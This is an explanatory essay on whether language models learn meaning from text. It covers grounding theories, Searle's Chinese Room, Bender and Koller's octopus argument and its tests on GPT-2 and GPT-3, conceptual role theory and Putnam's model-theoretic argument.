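# Do Language Models Learn Meaning or Only Form? Grounding, Human Feedback and Tests on Unseen Situations

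## Form, meaning and grounding

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and produce text in reply to a request. Because these models learn from text, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether they acquire the meaning of language or only its form. *Form* is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or the units of text a model processes. *Meaning* is the relation between an expression and something outside language, such as the relation between the word "sweater" and actual sweaters.

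Suppose a camper who has forgotten a pillow asks a model what to use instead, and the model correctly suggests a sweater stuffed with leaves. A person who gave this answer would probably know from experience that knitted cloth holds what is inside it and that leaves give way under a head without going completely flat. The model has never handled a sweater, but it may have learned enough about sweaters and leaves from text to work out that the combination would be soft. Or it may have produced the answer because "sweater", "leaves", "pillow" and "camping" tend to appear near one another. The answer looks the same either way, which is why psychologists' examples of this sort are now used to test language models.

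### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 processes as the three tokens "met", "aph" and "ysics". The pieces need not match the parts of the word that carry meaning.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. Given the words "The cat is on the", it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the probabilities with the token that came next, then changes the parameters slightly to make that token more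 probable in that context. Billions of these steps produce a model that writes fluently. The procedure does not reward truth as such, so the model also learns to predict false sentences that many people have written.

Researchers often use these probabilities to measure how unexpected a word is to a model. The measure is surprisal, which comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the standard definition:

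surprisal(word) = −log p(word | preceding words)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. In an invented example, if a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2 after "The cat is on the", "sofa" 1/8 and "moon" 1/1024, their surprisals are 1, 3 and 10 bits. For a word that spans several tokens, researchers add up the surprisals of the tokens, as in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026). If the three tokens of "metaphysics" have probabilities of 1/64, 1/2 and very nearly 1, each given what precedes it, the word has a surprisal of about 7 bits. Multiplying the probabilities to get about 1/128 and then taking the negative logarithm gives the same result.

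A high surprisal does not show why a model gave a word a low probability. "Moon" might have a high surprisal because cats and moons are seldom mentioned in the same sentence, or because a cat cannot be on the moon.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with very many dimensions. Training moves these points. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, "age" and "epoch" occur in similar contexts and end up close together, while "coffee" ends up far from both. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Directions in the space can matter too. In Word2Vec, a well-known early system, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Word2Vec had a single vector for "bank", which covered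 both the riverbank and the financial institution. Current models start with one vector per token and then adjust it based on the surrounding text, so the two senses of "bank" get different vectors.

The distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s, underlies all this. It holds that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings, so one can infer something about a word's meaning from where it occurs. J. R. Firth summarized the idea as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

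*An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) raises an obvious objection to the distributional hypothesis, that similar patterns of use can show that two words are alike in meaning without showing what either of them means. Someone who studied a large archive in an unknown script might discover that two words are nearly interchangeable and still have no idea whether they name fruits or crimes. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the computer scientist Kennington (2026) reports asking students what the word "red" means. They answer that red is a color, or they mention wavelengths and the cells of the eye, but a child learns the word by encountering red things. In Kennington's view, the word refers to things in the world, and people learn its meaning by experiencing them. The distributional hypothesis does not by itself connect words to things,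 though it leaves open how much of that connection a learner could reconstruct from text.

### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

The doubt is older than language models. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) raised it about a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A human reader will infer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, and the program could do the same. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI took this to show that the machine literally understood the story.

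Searle replied with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to identify symbols by shape alone and choose which symbols to hand out in response. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still does not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be sufficient for understanding, because formal symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

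Critics at Berkeley replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can insist that the memorized program forms a second system inside the man, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in such a system is the quality of its answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding was the point in dispute. Better programs do not help settle this dispute, because Searle's argument covers any formal program, whether people wrote its rules or a training procedure found them, and he grants from the start that the answers are perfect.

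Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, treated the Chinese Room as one example of a wider difficulty and added another: learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads from one string of meaningless symbols to the next. Harnad thought this would be difficult but not hopeless for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since cryptologists decipher ancient languages with the help of a first language and experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and a footnote makes the same claim about learning from the entire body of Chinese literature. Learning from a whole literature is close to what language models do in pretraining, but Harnad gave no separate argument that a literature contains no more to go on than a dictionary does.

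The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can have a meaning that is intrinsic to the system using them, and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed tying a basic stock of words to perception. A learner who can pick out horses and stripes by sight has grounded the words "horse" and "stripes". If someone then tells the learner that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the word "zebra" inherits its grounding from those words, and the learner could recognize a zebra on first seeing one. Harnad therefore accepted that words can teach meaning, but held that some words must first get their meaning in another way.

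*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) distinguishes Searle's question from Harnad's. Searle asks how a system could understand Chinese when the part of it that manipulates symbols does not. Harnad asks how a system's symbols could acquire meaning when it manipulates them by shape. A sufficiently capable robot could meet Harnad's main requirement without meeting Searle's. Searle considered a robot with a camera and moving limbs and argued that these add no understanding, since the man in the room could process the camera's signals as just more Chinese symbols. For Harnad, a machine that matched the full range of human abilities to recognize, sort and describe things would be grounded in the world, although even this would not guarantee that it had captured "subjective meaning".

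Harnad was criticizing the AI of his time, which applied explicit rules to discrete symbols, and his paper listed avoiding the symbol grounding problem as an advantage of neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but the networks Harnad had in mind learned to attach names to sensory input, which a model trained only on text does not have. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore restated the problem for vectors, asking how lists of numbers can be about anything in the world when the model only relates them to other lists of numbers. Replacing symbols with vectors does not solve this problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that language models can solve it through the history of their training.

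### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the difficulty is that "grounding" has become a name for several relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, picks out the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word to perception or bodily action | "Football" goes with the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch |
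| Relational | A word to other words | "Bachelor" goes with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation to another's | A listener asks for a garbled sentence again, until both agree on what the speaker said |
| Epistemic | A word to a store of information | MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, looked up symptoms in a base of rules about blood infections |

A text-only model clearly has relational grounding, because its vectors record how words are used in relation to other words, but it lacks sensorimotor grounding. People who agree on both points can still disagree about whether the model's words refer to anything.

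Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, by ruling out the alternatives, that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog leaves open what makes the image about dogs, and connecting it to a database entry leaves open the same question. Agreement between speakers doesn't answer it either, because that agreement relies on thoughts that must already be about something. Relations among words are not enough by themselves, since indefinitely many networks of words could be equally coherent, and something has to select the one that fits the actual world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts this conclusion but denies that anyone has yet solved the problem for language models, so both sides of the debate can use the classification.

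Coelho Mollo and Millière are a little unfair to Harnad in defining sensorimotor grounding as a link within a single system, from one representation to another. His account also included a causal link to the world, from the horse to the learner's eye and then to whatever past experience with horses had changed inside the learner. The disagreement is about whether the link to the world must run through the learner's own senses or can pass through other people and their writing.

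### Meaning, understanding and correct answers

People often confuse three questions: whether a model's words mean anything, whether the model understands them, and whether it answers correctly. An adding machine gives correct sums but, as Searle remarked, understands nothing. A child who says that seven times eight is 54 has understood the question but got the answer wrong. The sentences in a book mean something although the book understands nothing, but their meaning depends on writers and readers. The dispute about language models is whether their words have any meaning that does not depend on writers and readers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some do, and they repeat in a later essay that this would not imply that a model understands language or has a mind.

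Of the three, only correctness can be tested directly, and correct answers are weaker evidence about the other two than they seem. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose builders had stored in advance a sensible reply to everything an examiner might ask. It would converse perfectly by looking up its replies, but most philosophers would deny that it was intelligent. Language models memorize a good deal of their training text, so Millière and Buckner recommend treating lookup as the default explanation of a model's answers until evidence rules it out. For the camper's pillow, that means checking whether the answer was already in the training text or, better, asking about an unrecorded use for an object.

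Millière and Buckner also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. It is the argument that a model cannot have some ability because it only predicts tokens. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. One would have to show that a system that only predicts tokens cannot have the ability in question.

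Claims about meaning sometimes come with predictions about performance. Harnad noted that engineers who want only good performance have no reason to insist on intrinsic meaning, but he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that text alone cannot teach meaning, expected that a system with only form would eventually make mistakes that exposed this. Experiments can count against these predictions, but not against Searle's argument, because he accepted from the start that a system without understanding could answer every question correctly.

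Developers now also train models on images, on the results of running code and on people's judgements of the models' answers. An argument about what text alone can teach therefore applies most directly to a base model, which has been pretrained on text and not trained further.

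## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning from text comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they objected to the habit of describing models such as Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, as "understanding" language. In their view, training on form alone gives a system "a priori no way to learn meaning". The argument is a priori because it rests on what the training data contain rather than on how well any particular model performs.

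### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" and "meaning" in the senses already defined, and they make the second precise with sets. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. The meaning relation is

M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression e with an intent i that a speaker can use it to convey. The same expression can belong to many pairs. For example, "It's cold in here" can be a plain report, a request to shut the window or a complaint to a landlord. On this definition, understanding an expression means working out from e which i the speaker had in mind.

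"It's cold in here" has a meaning that stays the same on all these occasions, which linguists call its conventional or standing meaning. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs the expressions of a language with their standing meanings. Bender and Koller leave open what a standing meaning is, requiring only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true of a given situation. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent, and the listener works back from that meaning to the intent, using the situation and some guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

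Both relations therefore link expressions to something outside language, although not always to something in the physical world, since people also talk about bank balances and numbers. A body of text contains members of E but none of I or S. The authors conclude that text holds too little signal for a learner to acquire either relation.

### The octopus test

They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and begins answering in B's place. The question is whether A will notice.

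The islanders mostly exchange small talk to pass the evenings. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus might pass for an islander in these exchanges, because the messages are mainly sociable and a reply only has to fit with what came before.

A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. It can notice that A's message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B tended to answer with praise, so it sends praise. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that this is because the reply's meaning comes entirely from A, who assumes that the words come from someone with an intent and then supplies that intent.

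Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Unlike praise, a useful answer requires connecting words to bears and sticks, as well as some inventiveness. Bender and Koller expect the octopus's reply to reveal the deception.

With each stage, a good reply depends more on what is on the islands. It also depends on something A and B have never discussed. This complicates the lesson, because a human B who had grown up without hearing of bears might be no more helpful than the octopus.

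### Java without outputs and photographs without captions

The bear stage tests inventiveness as well as meaning. Bender and Koller add two cases that don't require inventiveness. In one, a model of any design trains for any length of time on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. It sees only the code, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs. The examiner then gives it a program and asks for the output.

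In the other case, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. The examiner then shows it a photograph of dogs and asks how many are jumping. Or the examiner says that Kim looked at the picture and said "What a cute dog!", then asks which region of the picture is cute.

The paper calls these tests "ridiculous" and unfair, and says that this is its point. Someone who knows what Java means can run a Java program, and someone who knows what English means can answer questions about a picture. The tests seem unfair only because the training data contain nothing that connects Java code to its output or English words to the dogs in a picture.

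The lack of paired examples does not by itself make the photograph task impossible. Elsewhere, the paper discusses translation systems that Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained in 2018 on separate collections of text in two languages, without any sentence paired with its translation. Such a system must find the correspondence between the languages from patterns within each collection. Words and photographs have much less in common than two human languages do, so the photograph task may still be impossible.

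Bender and Koller concede that if these translation systems became as accurate as ones trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that such accuracy could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. The translations alone could not show which interpretation is correct.

### What children need

Bender and Koller reject the claim, sometimes made in defense of language models, that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite a passing remark by Catherine Snow and colleagues that Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl found that infants in English-speaking homes could learn to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

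Much of the other evidence concerns joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar found larger vocabularies in toddlers whose caregivers more often named whatever the child was already looking at. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff found that the more babies of 10 or 11 months followed an adult's gaze while vocalizing, the more words they tended to understand seven or eight months later. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller conclude that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that "we should not expect machines to do so either".

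These studies are good evidence about children but weak support for the claim about machines. The infants in Kuhl's study failed to learn sounds, which count as form under the argument's own definition, and language models learn form very well without social interaction. Television also shows things while people talk about them, so it offers more than form, and the children still did not learn from it. Small children seem to need a social partner to learn any part of a language, perhaps because of attention and motivation. A learner without that need could differ from children in what it can learn from text.

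### A claim about meaning and a prediction about tests

In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott distinguishes two positions in the dispute. Under "axiomatic rejection", models cannot understand because they lack something that understanding requires. Under the "duck test", a model that behaves in every way as if it understands probably does. Trott puts Bender and Koller's paper in the first group and notes that, on this view, a model's success on a test of understanding shows only that the test was bad.

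Besides its axiom, the paper makes a prediction, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. Searle made no such prediction, since the man in his room answers perfectly. Readers disagreed over which of the two claims the paper was making, and the researcher Julian Michael collected many of their comments in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Koller told one reader that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner's failure to learn meaning. Bender wrote that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and that whether the octopus could fool A was not really the point.

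Michael points out that the prediction is supposed to follow from the claim about meaning, not the other way round. If the octopus failed with the bear, that would not prove that text cannot teach meaning, since it might have failed for some other reason. A success ought to count against the claim, but the prediction is only that the system would fail some unspecified test, so a model could pass any number of tests without refuting the prediction.

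### The bear and the sum, from GPT-2 onward

The paper's appendices contain two tests. For one of them, in December 2019, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a scene in which a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only some sticks, and a survivalist begins to explain what to do. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and later give the bear all the sticks. In another, he tells Robinson to place the sticks over his head, and says that Robinson's heart will then stop and he will feel no fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. Bender and Koller thought the answers were useless because GPT-2 did not know what the words meant.

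They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and one completion gave no number. Here they made a definite prediction, writing that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The prediction was already false when the paper came out in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model trained in the same way, that May. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, given some worked examples in the prompt, got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one. Its developers searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so memory of particular sums cannot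 explain much of its accuracy.

GPT-3 also did better with the bear. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3 and got correct arithmetic and, "with some cajoling", reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Gwern used the raw model, with no training beyond pretraining, so the result is directly relevant to what text can teach. Later chatbots need no cajoling. In MakeUseOf's *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness*, ChatGPT's advice on a pack of wolves was to stay calm, not run, look big and keep eye contact, which the site found similar to its earlier advice on fighting a bear. But ChatGPT has had a good deal of post-training, so its answers are weaker evidence about what text alone can teach.

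GPT-2's early failures may not be evidence that text alone cannot teach meaning. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with Robinson and a bear is more likely to be a comic story than a safety leaflet. Michael calls such tests "out-of-task" and gives the example of BERT, which ranked "robin" first and "bird" second when asked to complete "A robin is not a". This need not mean that BERT was ignorant of robins, because it was trained to guess which word a writer had used, whether or not the sentence was true. The same objection does not apply to the octopus, which is tested on imitating B, the task it has been practicing.

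Gwern argued that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. This rule is sound for a single prompt, but if people applied it without limit, no failure would ever count as evidence that a model lacked an ability. The models' admirers could then dismiss any failure, just as critics can dismiss any success by appealing to an unspecified "sufficiently sensitive test". A model that fails under many fair prompts, while passing similar tests in the same format, probably lacks the ability.

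The later answers show that a model trained only on text can do sums it has not memorized and give usable advice about a bear, but not how it arrived at the advice. Michael suspected that GPT-3 was roughly recalling what the National Park Service tells hikers, and thought that the amount of coaxing it needed counted against it. A had also asked for a weapon made of sticks, not for advice to look big and back away. People have been writing about the bear example since 2020, so a current model may have learned good answers from discussions of the octopus thought experiment. A better test would need a situation that nobody has written about.

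### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument starts from two premises, that meaning links form to something outside language and that the training data contain only form, and concludes that the system cannot learn meaning. It also needs a third premise, that a learner cannot acquire what its data do not contain. Bender later stated this premise explicitly to TIME, saying that to expect a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic".

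This is false as a general rule, because a model can learn about something its data never mentions. Suppose a notebook records only whether a person carried an umbrella each day. A statistical model that assumes two hidden conditions behind the record can infer that one tends to last three days, with the umbrella carried on nearly all of them, and the other tends to last a week, with the umbrella hardly ever carried. The model has then recovered part of the weather's pattern from a record that doesn't include the weather. Michael makes this objection with hidden Markov models, the standard tool for such problems, and adds that specifying the kind of hidden structure in advance helps the model a lot.

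What the umbrella model cannot discover is that one of its two conditions is rain. The same limit applies to M. Take any one-to-one map π that shuffles the intents in I, and define

M′ = {(e, π(i)) : (e, i) ∈ M}

A second community of speakers could follow M′ and have the intent π(i) whenever our speakers would have i. The two communities would write exactly the same texts, so a learner could not tell from any amount of text which community wrote it. To this extent, Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition.

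But expressions that share an intent under M still share one after the shuffle, under M′, and intents that tend to follow one another still do. Text might therefore teach a learner how intents are related, but not which intents they are. Philosophers who accept conceptual role theory, which holds that an expression's meaning lies in its relations to other expressions, would say that such a learner already has meaning, though it does not by Bender and Koller's definition.

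The shuffle also raises a problem for the prediction that a learner trained only on text will fail a typed test. If both communities write the same texts, a learner that has mastered the pattern can converse as well as a member of either, and no typed conversation will expose the missing link. To predict failure, Bender and Koller need the stronger premise that text does not teach even the pattern well enough. That premise is about what learning procedures can achieve, so no definition of meaning can establish it.

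Michael extends the octopus story to ask how much a learner still lacks once it has the pattern. In this version, the octopus has worked out from the messages alone where every color word falls on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but it doesn't know what any of these six terms means. It swims up to the island, and A shows it examples of each. It can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Harnad's child learned "horse" and "stripes" by sight and then "zebra" from words, while the octopus starts with words and then learns by sight.

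Bender granted something close to this in the discussion that Michael quotes. Bender wrote that language is full of structure, so a learner with a foothold outside it could in principle "combine the toe hold + the structure to get a long ways". The disagreement is then about how small the foothold can be. If six demonstrations are enough to teach the octopus all the color words, it is misleading to say that it had learned nothing about their meaning underwater, even if text alone did not fully teach it what they mean.

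### Traces of intent in text

The islanders write each message to communicate something. Bender and Koller acknowledge this and conclude that language models learn "some reflection of meaning into the linguistic form", which they consider very useful but incomplete.

A reader of dialogue often gets evidence of a speaker's intent from the reply. If one person types "It's cold in here" and the other answers "Sorry, I'll shut the window", the remark was a request, or at least the listener took it as one. A learner that predicts replies well has to be sensitive to the difference between requests and plain reports, because they get different answers. Bender and Koller could respond that "I'll shut the window" is just another string, and that the octopus has never seen a window. This is true, but it again concerns the link to the world and gives no reason to think that the octopus would confuse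 requests with reports.

Other writers go further and hold that the words in a training text already refer to things in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes a causal chain that runs from things in the world to human practices, then to language, and then through the training data to a model's parameters. On this view, the chain can give a model a derivative kind of reference. Rhee draws on Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that the strings in a model's input have a history of people using them to refer to things. People rely on similar histories when they talk about what they have never perceived, such as Napoleon or electrons.

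This may explain what a model's words refer to, but it does not fully answer Bender and Koller's argument, because they define meaning as a relation, M, between expressions and communicative intents. A model's word "Napoleon" could refer to Napoleon because historians used the name for him, and the model could still fail to identify why someone had mentioned him.

### Two objections the authors answered

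Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help, in reply to critics who often said that there is so much text that it must be enough. Their octopus can already listen for as long as it likes. The shuffled intents show that they are right that more text does not supply the link to the world. They also argued that an octopus with endless text could not keep giving good answers without knowing what they meant, because people constantly form new intents and it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. It might score well on tests that do not demand perfection, but it would not understand as a person does.

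This second reply assumes that a system that hasn't learned meaning can only memorize. GPT-3's arithmetic is a small-scale counterexample, because the model got most sums right without having seen them. Either it had learned something about what "plus" means, contrary to the paper's claim that this was impossible, or a system can generalize to new cases without learning meaning, and the reply fails.

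Another objection was that the vectors inside a network are themselves a kind of meaning. Bender and Koller accept that vectors capture similarity between words, but regard this as "only a weak reflection" of meaning. They argue that the vectors cannot be standing meanings because they have no interpretation, or communicative intents because they are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. The first reason restates the grounding problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's training history can solve. The second depends on what models can do, and GPT-2, which Bender and Koller had tested, was a poor guide to that even in 2020.

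### What goes beyond form

Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on form alone. They counted photographs paired with text as more than form, along with records of conversation that include signs of whether the listener understood the speaker, such as the listener's eye movements or emotional stress. They also exempted models pretrained on text and then trained on a task like reading comprehension, because the task's examples show how pieces of text are related in meaning. In a common format, each example is a pair of sentences, labeled "entailed" if the second follows from the first. They wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated model "might learn some aspects of meaning" from such data.

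They also warned that good scores after such training can mislead. Studies in 2019 by Tom McCoy and colleagues and by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had shown that BERT did well on tests of this kind by exploiting quirks in the data. In one such case, as Trott recounts it, BERT's performance fell to chance once researchers removed the telltale words.

Bender and Koller's most far-reaching concession was that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests. Programmers publish these tests along with their code, and each one specifies what a piece of the program should return for a given input. The model could learn meaning from them only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. It would then have "partial grounding" as well as form.

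Michael doubts that the developer needs to do anything. A typical unit test contains a line like assertEquals(f(x), y), which says that the function f returns y when given x. A model that has read as far as the comma has to predict y, and the surest way to do that is to work out what f does to x. Next-token prediction therefore already rewards running code. Other clues are less direct. For example, programs nearly always look up items in a list using whole numbers within a certain range, which constrains what the arithmetic leading up to those numbers can mean. Michael cautions that programmers choose their test cases in biased ways, so a model might learn the biases along with the rules of Java and be unable to tell them apart.

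Unit tests are a problem for Bender and Koller's argument whether or not they count as grounding. If they do, then so does ordinary web text, because it is full of worked sums and of questions followed by answers. Hardly any real language model would then have trained on form alone, so the argument may be correct but would apply to almost none of them. If unit tests are just more form, then form can teach a model what programs do, and the Java case no longer supports the conclusion. Bender and Koller saw a version of this problem in "tl;dr", which web users write before a summary and which prompts a model to produce one. They left open whether such a cue "provides a training signal that goes beyond pure form".

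### Present models

The argument was made about the models of 2020 and applies only partly to current ones. A current chatbot has usually been trained on captioned pictures, example answers, human judgements of its own answers and the results of running code. "Climbing towards NLU" accepts that photographs paired with text and labelled relations between texts go beyond form. Running code supplies the inputs and outputs that the paper's hypothetical learner, trained only on Java code, lacked. It is less clear that human judgements go beyond form, since they might teach a model only which wordings people like. For these systems, the argument supports a weaker claim, that a model can learn meaning only to the extent that its data reflect what people intend.

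Bender has continued to apply the stronger claim to chatbots. In March 2025 the Computer History Museum in California staged a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that language models train only on the form of words, without the context in which people use them, and that a chatbot's output makes sense only because the reader makes sense of it. The example of A and the coconut catapult illustrates the second point. Bender also said that the claim that chatbots understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the relevant data must not be hidden. On this view, prompting a model for text mostly tests how closely the model fits its training data.

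Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but thought one could judge a model's understanding by questioning it at length and in depth. Bender's demand for open data is persuasive here, because an outsider who does not know what a model was trained on cannot easily tell a new answer from a memorized one. The claim that models train only on form is harder to defend. It described GPT-2 fairly well, but anyone applying it to a chatbot trained on captioned pictures would have to withdraw the concessions made in 2020 or show that the added training makes no difference.

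## Whether meaning needs senses and action or only relations among words

According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning depends mainly on how the concept behind it relates to other concepts, and a learner could pick up many of those relations from text. Critics reply that a network of relations must still connect to the world somewhere, and many of them think only senses and a body can make that connection.

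### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to language models. They start with expressions that mean something without referring to anything, such as "justice" and "wit", which do not pick out objects. Nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but the phrase is easy to understand. San Francisco has no king, yet people can reason about where he would live if it had one. Expressions can also share a referent and differ in meaning, as in Gottlob Frege's example of "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus.

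Even a word for an ordinary object can apply to things nobody has thought of yet. A postage stamp is usually a small piece of printed paper, but Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. In each case, roughly, someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people didn't have to learn anything new about stamps to know that they could buy them with a credit card.

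Logic is the purest case of meaning that comes from relations among symbols. A symbol means "and" if joining two sentences with it gives a true sentence when both are true and a false one otherwise. The symbol doesn't need to refer to anything. Physics is a slightly less pure case. The equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them, and most people can reason with it with only a vague idea of what "force" refers to.

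If the theory is right, nobody can tell from a model's training data alone that its words lack meaning, without examining how the model's internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to be a good source of these relations because people wrote it while using the concepts in question. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein's parts correctly around a zinc ion, although it was never shown one.

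Relations among words can capture a surprising amount about meaning. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, describe a method from 1997 that only records which words occur in which documents and then compresses those records. It scored 64.4% on synonym questions from an English test, about the same as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen ask how such methods can capture so much about meaning without any senses, which they call the "distributional paradox". Their preliminary answer is that languages have evolved over many generations to suit human minds, so the statistics of a language already reflect how people think.

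These arguments make it hard to hold that meaning is only reference. They are weaker against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by communicative intents, because a speaker can have an intent about justice or an imaginary accordion. To answer Bender and Koller under that definition, Piantadosi and Hill also need models to have intents. They think models probably plan what to say in some implicit way, but this is the more speculative part of their case.

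Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. In their view, Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the concept of water. This comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because people who know no chemistry can still point to water and drink it, while the octopus cannot use any of its words to pick out a thing.

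### Putnam's objection

In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed an argument showing that relations among words alone do little to determine what those words refer to. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarizes a version in which "cat" could refer to cherries without changing which sentences are true. The example of the two communities that write identical texts with different intents is a variation on the same idea.

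Suppose the world contains only a cat, a mat and a tree. The cat is on the mat, the mat is bigger than the cat, and the tree is bigger than both. One can make each name refer to a different thing and reinterpret "on" and "bigger than" so that the same sentences stay true.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | the cat | the mat |
| "mat" | the mat | the tree |
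| "tree" | the tree | the cat |
| "is on" | holds of cat and mat | holds of mat and tree |
| "is bigger than" | holds of mat and cat, tree and cat, tree and mat | holds of tree and mat, cat and mat, cat and tree |

"The tree is bigger than the mat" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the shuffled interpretation, "tree" refers to the cat and "mat" to the tree, and the list for "is bigger than" includes that pair, so the sentence is still true. "The mat is on the cat" is false on both. The procedure works for any number of things and relations, so even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words refer to.

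A conceptual role theorist can accept this and say that the words never got their meaning from reference. That is a good answer for "and", whose role consists entirely in how it combines with other symbols. It is less convincing for "cat", because someone who wants to know where the cat is needs the word to refer to the cat rather than the mat.

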